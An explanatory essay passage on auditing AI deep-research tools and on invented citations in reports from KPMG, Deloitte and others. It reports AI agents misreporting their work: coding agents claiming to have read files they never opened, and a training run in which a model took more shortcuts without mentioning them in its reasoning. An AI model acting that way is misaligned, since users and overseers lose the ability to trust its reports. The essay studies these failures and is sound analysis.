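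A complete list of searches would still leave out much of the agent's judgment. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran research agents on pairs of prompts that differed in one fact about the user (*What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*). Suppose one governor says that the school can afford phone lockers and another says that it can't. Both runs might look for the same studies and then reasonably recommend different policies.

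The team scored how far each pair differed in the direction the fact would suggest, from 0 for no difference on average to 1 for a consistent difference. Search and reading requests scored 0.15, and final recommendations scored 0.83. In 28 pairs, the requests showed no difference and model judges could classify both recommendations, and in 27 of those pairs the recommendations differed as expected. A reviewer who saw only the two lists of requests would usually have had no clue that the recommendations would differ.

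The two scores aren't on a common scale, as Liu and colleagues point out, so 0.83 doesn't mean the effect on recommendations was more than five times as large. In more than a third of the 110 pairs, the judges couldn't classify the recommendations. But a tool can clearly make an important decision after it has finished searching, and that decision won't appear in a search log.

### Does written reasoning reflect what the model did?

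Reasoning summaries are supposed to fill this gap. To be reliable, a summary has to match the model's full reasoning, and that reasoning has to match what the model did. OpenAI has warned that summaries may not match the full reasoning. Most research is about the second requirement, which researchers call faithfulness. None of the evidence below comes from deep research products, so it shows what can go wrong with written reasoning but not how often it does in Gemini or ChatGPT.

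Researchers can't directly observe why a model gave an answer, so they look for inconsistencies. They might add a hint to a question and see whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the hint. They might also insert a mistake into the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have been relying on that reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models, the kind behind deep research tools, were generally more faithful than other models but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a model can appear faithful while leaving key factors out of its reasoning. In the phone-ban run, the model might write that it chose the national evaluation because it was official, even though it would have used whatever came first in the search results.

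Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved more than it had. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

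This accident in one training run shows that reasoning can become cleaner and less informative at the same time. It doesn't establish how much the reasoning in Google's products leaves out.

Agents can also misreport their work after finishing it. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on reviewing sets of code or documents, then compared their reports with the transcripts. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file. In about four out of five of those, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs with such false claims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

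In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Zhang (2026) found similar problems in real conversations with developers. The study used cases where the agent later admitted its report was wrong. Some agents had misreported what they observed, and others had credited evidence to the wrong source. Sorting out a false report took the user an average of 4.3 more messages.

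A deep research tool's work is fairly close to reviewing documents. If the governor asks the tool whether it read the whole evaluation, a "yes" is weak evidence. A log showing that it opened only pages 1 to 12 of 90 would prove that it hadn't, because software recorded each page as the tool opened it.

### Would anyone read a full record?

One objection to fuller records is their length. Someone who asked for a report to save time won't read a record as long as a book, so a short summary may be more useful than a complete log.

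But a person who doubts one sentence needs only the texts that led to it. The Space Force claim passed through a short answer, a note and a sentence, and the hard part was finding them among everything else. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that tracing takes more effort than reading when someone checks a research report. It proposes measuring the effort an audit takes, how many claims have a recorded source, whether those sources are sound, and whether the report discloses contradictions. A huge log with no index would do badly on the first measure.

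ClaimWriter already keeps the necessary links for its own use, and can update the report when a source changes. A product built this way could let the governor click a sentence to see the passage and the extracted fact behind it. The rest of the record could stay hidden until someone needed it.

Software could also trace errors through the record, though current results are mixed. In *AgentHallu* (2026), GPT-5 did worse on longer runs, identifying the step responsible for a hallucination 40.3% of the time in runs of up to five steps and 23.9% in runs of 11 or more. A run with 80 searches would be much longer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested automatic auditors on 2,790 real runs in which people had marked the harmful errors. An agent that followed individual claims and what they depended on did better than a model given the whole record at once.

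*Hearsay* (2026) reports more encouraging figures for auditing agents' records in general. In one set of tests, auditors attributed the fault correctly 86% of the time with a trace, compared with 17% in the least favourable condition.

Even when a record links every claim to evidence, someone still has to check that the evidence supports the claim. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a project that logged its whole writing process and registered 167 claims, each with at least one piece of evidence. An independent audit of a sample of 30 found the evidence sufficient for only 10. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports a hand check of unsupported numbers in AI-written papers. Most were real results from the agent's own files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the record would not catch these errors.

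Fuller records have other drawbacks. They may contain private documents or a company's confidential searches, and someone has to store and protect them. Showing customers the model's full reasoning could also give AI companies a reason to train the model to look careful, and Google's accident suggests what might happen if they did.

That last risk is smaller for search queries, page texts and the notes agents pass to one another, because the system uses them to do the work. A model can write a flattering explanation of its search without affecting the results, but changing the query to make the search look better also changes which pages it gets.

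## Published reports whose invented references passed human review

AI companies advise users to check citations before relying on a report. Several large organisations have published reports citing works that don't exist, even though they had staff and clients who could have checked. The two best-documented cases involve the consulting firms KPMG and Deloitte. Nobody has established that either firm used a deep research tool, so the cases are evidence about human review, not about how often those tools make mistakes.

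### KPMG's report on AI

In October 2025 KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how businesses use AI to serve their customers. One section consists of short case studies from different countries and has 45 references. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, published a check of all 45, *Chasing the Hallucinations*. According to GPTZero, only five accurately identified a real source.

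The references had no web addresses, so GPTZero had to work out which source KPMG meant. For 28 of them it found a likely match with a different title, author or date. One reference lists a Japanese railway company as the author of a 2019 work called "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications". The closest match is a press release headed "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance", which doesn't mention AI. The remaining 12 references were too vague to trace.

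Most of the 28 are therefore altered references to real pages, not references to works that never existed. GPTZero classed 16 as hallucinations and the other 12 as uncertain. Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, it marked down one reference partly for crediting Salesforce with a survey that YouGov had carried out for the company, which a human writer might easily do.

GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported the case studies. Combining the two sets of verdicts gives this table:

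| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Source supports the case study | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Details wrong, GPTZero unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Details wrong, classed as a hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Too vague to trace (12) | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its case study, compared with six of the 16 "hallucinations". An editor who corrected every title would have fixed the reference list but left at least 14 case studies without full support.

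KPMG wrote that the Swiss bank UBS uses AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance, and cited a magazine article by its correct title. GPTZero found that the article didn't describe AI agents, and UBS told the Financial Times that KPMG's claims were "factually incorrect".

The best independent confirmation is the newspaper's article, which Swissinfo republished as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. Swiss Federal Railways called KPMG's description of its AI agents "not accurate", and Transport for London called a similar claim "misleading". KPMG had also written that the health service in Greater Manchester uses AI agents to predict hospital readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals. The press release behind this claim was about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer.

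These responses matter because GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding invented references. It also concedes that its software raises false alarms more often than it misses errors, because it flags anything it can't verify online. The four organisations confirmed that KPMG had described them wrongly, though they couldn't know whether AI was the cause.

KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. It said it expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, which include human oversight to validate content and verify sources. KPMG didn't name a tool. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the AI system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed.

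GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents, and that the tool added agents to stories about ordinary software. That would be the gap-filling described earlier. GPTZero also suspects that a referencing tool garbled the titles, which would be a separate fault at a later stage. Nine of the references, including four of the five accurate ones, are formatted differently from the rest, so more than one tool or person may have worked on the list.

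A reviewer could have found a problem with little skill or time, because looking up any two of the 45 references at random gave a 99% chance of finding at least one that was wrong or untraceable. GPTZero suspects that no one at KPMG checked. This calculation makes that plausible, although someone may have noticed problems with the titles and thought they didn't matter.

The report stayed online for more than seven months. Trade publications and a large Czech newspaper repeated its claims, and GPTZero showed that ChatGPT and Gemini cited it. Restricting a deep research run to the websites of well-known consultancies would not have excluded it.

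### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte's client checked the report's references before publication. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm in December 2024 to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. According to emails the department has since released, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues" on 1 July 2025, three days before the final version was due. Nine were about broken links in the footnotes and three were about page numbers.

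The official had evidently clicked on links throughout a long document. This couldn't expose the invented books and articles, because they had no links.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the invented references after publication and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). Two of them were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she hadn't written either. Deloitte had cited one of these books in six footnotes of the final report, each with exact page numbers. It had also quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

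The department then checked about 140 references in the final report and marked 46 for review. For about half of these, its staff couldn't find the work or the section of law Deloitte cited. Many of the others had small errors, such as a wrong year or two authors with their first names mixed up.

Deloitte cited an ombudsman's report by the wrong number in five footnotes. The department flagged the mistake in three of them and marked the other two accurate, even though its staff were looking specifically for errors.

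Deloitte's explanation changed. On 22 August it proposed to tell the press that the content of each article was accurate and that a few titles "did not fully match" their sources. On 2 September it told Australia's finance department that staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released a letter dated 8 September containing a complaint that Deloitte had never told the department about this cause and a request for the return of the final A$97,587.11 payment. Deloitte later gave a partial refund.

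Which AI tool Deloitte used on the citations is unknown. The revised report discloses the use of GPT-4o, running on the department's own Microsoft cloud service, and *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes Rudge calling this disclosure a "confession". But in its letter, the department treats that use as a separate matter. The department had approved specific AI tools for analysing computer code, and it doesn't name the AI that Deloitte used on the citations. The disclosure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o invented the books.

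According to Deloitte, AI was first used at the formatting stage. If so, the case has nothing to do with deep research. However, two footnotes suggest a wider role, because they contain fragments such as "dewr.gov.au+2" that resemble the short source labels in ChatGPT's answers. Someone may have copied the references from a chatbot that had searched the web, but an ordinary search could leave the same fragments as a deep research run.

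The department's checklist shows a further problem with the references Deloitte offered as replacements. Deloitte suggested the same book chapter, co-written by Crawford, for all six footnotes to the invented book. It also suggested replacing an invented article about social security, attributed to Carolyn Adams, with a real article by Adams about the office of Australia's information commissioner.

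Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. This may be true of findings from interviews and computer code. But a source found afterwards to fill a gap can't have been the basis for the original sentence, and in the corrected report, six passages that had cited different pages of a book all relied on one chapter.

Readers of the finished report found these errors but couldn't have identified the cause. That came out in letters between Deloitte and two government departments, which served as a partial record of the process.

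### Cases in government and the courts

In April 2026 South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy because of invented references. At least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes an official explanation that AI-generated citations were the most plausible cause, but the explanation does not identify a product.

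The same month, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to an American judge for a bankruptcy filing with AI-generated errors, including misreadings of the bankruptcy code. In May the accounting firm EY withdrew a study of loyalty schemes over apparently invented footnotes. In August TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported similar problems in several publications by PwC, whose researchers had run the citation test described earlier.

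| Case | What the organisation did | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG, report on AI | Removed it and began a review | Unknown; GPTZero suspects an AI research tool |
| Deloitte, report for the Australian government | Corrected it and gave a partial refund | Generative AI for completing and formatting citations; product unknown |
| South Africa, draft AI policy | Withdrew it | Unknown |
| Sullivan & Cromwell, court filing | Apologised to the judge | AI, but product unknown |
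| EY, study of loyalty schemes | Withdrew it | Unknown |

The available evidence doesn't show that a deep research tool invented the references in any of these cases, because a chatbot without web access or a referencing program can also produce a plausible title for a work that doesn't exist. To identify the tool responsible, investigators would need the prompts, the output or the activity record, which organisations in trouble rarely publish.

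Expert reviewers can miss invented references too. Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero had found more than 100 invented references in papers that specialists had reviewed and the conference had accepted. Reviewers' main job is to judge the methods and results, and they may assume that authors have read what they cite.

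### How often readers check

Most people seem to open very few of the links in AI answers. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary with its search results, they clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits. Someone who has waited half an hour for a research report has more reason to check it, so the rate for deep research may well be higher.

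Citations can also increase trust without anyone opening them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

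The public cases fit this pattern. The precise page numbers Deloitte cited for an invented book made it look as if the writer had consulted it. They also made the claim easier to disprove, but only for a reader who looked for the book.

Checking every citation can take up much of the time a tool saves. OpenAI estimated that its sample report on gas mixtures saved a researcher four hours. If a report has 60 citations and each takes four minutes to check, which is quick for a long document, checking them all would take four hours.

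The balance is better for larger jobs. Most of the experts who rated OpenAI's early reports estimated that a person would need at least 10 hours to do the same work, so four hours of checking would still save at least six. But these estimates cover writing time, and a fair comparison would also measure how long people take to check the report and fix the errors they find.

### What a spot check can find

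A reader with less time might check five citations at random. Suppose that 6 of the report's 60 citations don't support their claims, a rate close to that of the invented references in South Africa's policy. The chance that all five are good is:

(54/60) × (53/59) × (52/58) × (51/57) × (50/56) ≈ 0.58

Each fraction is the number of good citations left divided by the total number left. The spot check therefore finds at least one bad citation about 42% of the time. It finds 0.5 bad citations on average (5 × 6/60), so even when it finds any, five usually remain in the report.

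If 27 of the 60 are unsupported (45%, similar to the result for Claude Opus 4.6 in the PwC test), the chance of finding at least one rises to about 96%.

| Citations checked, out of 60 | Chance of finding at least one, if 6 are bad | Chance of finding all 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 0% |
| 23 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 99% | 1% |
| 59 | 100% | 90% |

A spot check can expose a very unreliable report, but passing one is weak evidence that a report is reliable. Five good citations in a row are strong evidence only against error rates of around 45% or more. A spot check also can't show which of the unchecked claims are wrong. Even someone who checks 59 of the 60 citations has a one in ten chance of missing a bad one.

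This assumes that the reader picks citations at random. People are more likely to click the first few links or links to familiar websites. If the tool cites well-known websites more accurately than obscure ones, checking those links will make the report look more accurate than it is.

Checking the claims that would change a decision protects it better than checking citations at random. The school governor deciding whether to ban phones should first check the rise in maths results, for example. The governor would learn little about the other 59 citations, but an error in the number of countries with bans might not affect the decision.

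Sometimes a careful reader can't reach a verdict at all. In On Line Opinion's *Not wrong. Just untraceable* (2026), Amartya Kumar describes checking 194 citations from 30 AI-generated research briefings with a colleague. They opened each link and compared the source with the claim:

| Verdict | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 50 | 26% |
| Broken link or no such source | 95 | 49% |
| Real source that says something different | 17 | 9% |
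| No link | 1 | 1% |
| Unverifiable | 31 | 16% |

Kumar worries most about the 31 unverifiable citations. Readers can tell something is wrong when a link is dead, but an unverifiable citation looks like any other footnote and can pass from one briefing to the next. Kumar proposes printing the verdict next to each claim, including "not established" where the checker couldn't decide.

These briefings have a far higher share of broken citations than Rao and colleagues found for commercial tools, so they may not be typical of deep research reports. But the proposal would help with any deep research report. The department's staff kept a similar list for Deloitte's references, and that list became public only after a freedom of information request.

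### People make citation errors too

Defenders of AI tools can fairly reply that human writers also cite sources that don't support their claims. Jergas and Baethge have twice combined studies in which researchers checked citations in medical journals against the works cited. In their 2015 review, about 25% of citations misrepresented the source in some way, and about 12% did so seriously. In their 2025 update, which included more studies, the figures were about 17% and 8%.

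At the more recent rate, a paper with 60 citations would have about ten errors, five of them serious. The report in the spot-check example had six unsupported citations, which would be fairly ordinary by this standard. Anyone who rejects AI reports because a tenth of their citations are wrong should be equally suspicious of many journal articles.

How the AI tools compare with humans depends on the test. The failure rates in DeepResearch Bench, 10% to 22%, overlap with the human figures, while those of the leading models in the PwC test, 23% to 61%, are clearly higher. But medical papers differ from general research reports, and the human studies didn't use the PwC parser's strict rule about earlier sentences.

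The reply is weaker for invented works. Someone who misreads an article has usually found it, and a reader can look it up and see what went wrong, but nobody can look up the invented book on welfare law attributed to Crawford. People sometimes copy references they haven't read, which can spread errors and even references to works that don't exist, but a model can invent a new reference each time it writes.

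Deep research tools can also increase the amount of checking needed. A person who takes a week to write a report with six bad citations out of 60 gives colleagues six errors to find that week. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed its top subscribers 250 deep research runs a month. If each run produced a similar report, a subscriber who used them all would have 1,500 bad citations to find among 15,000.
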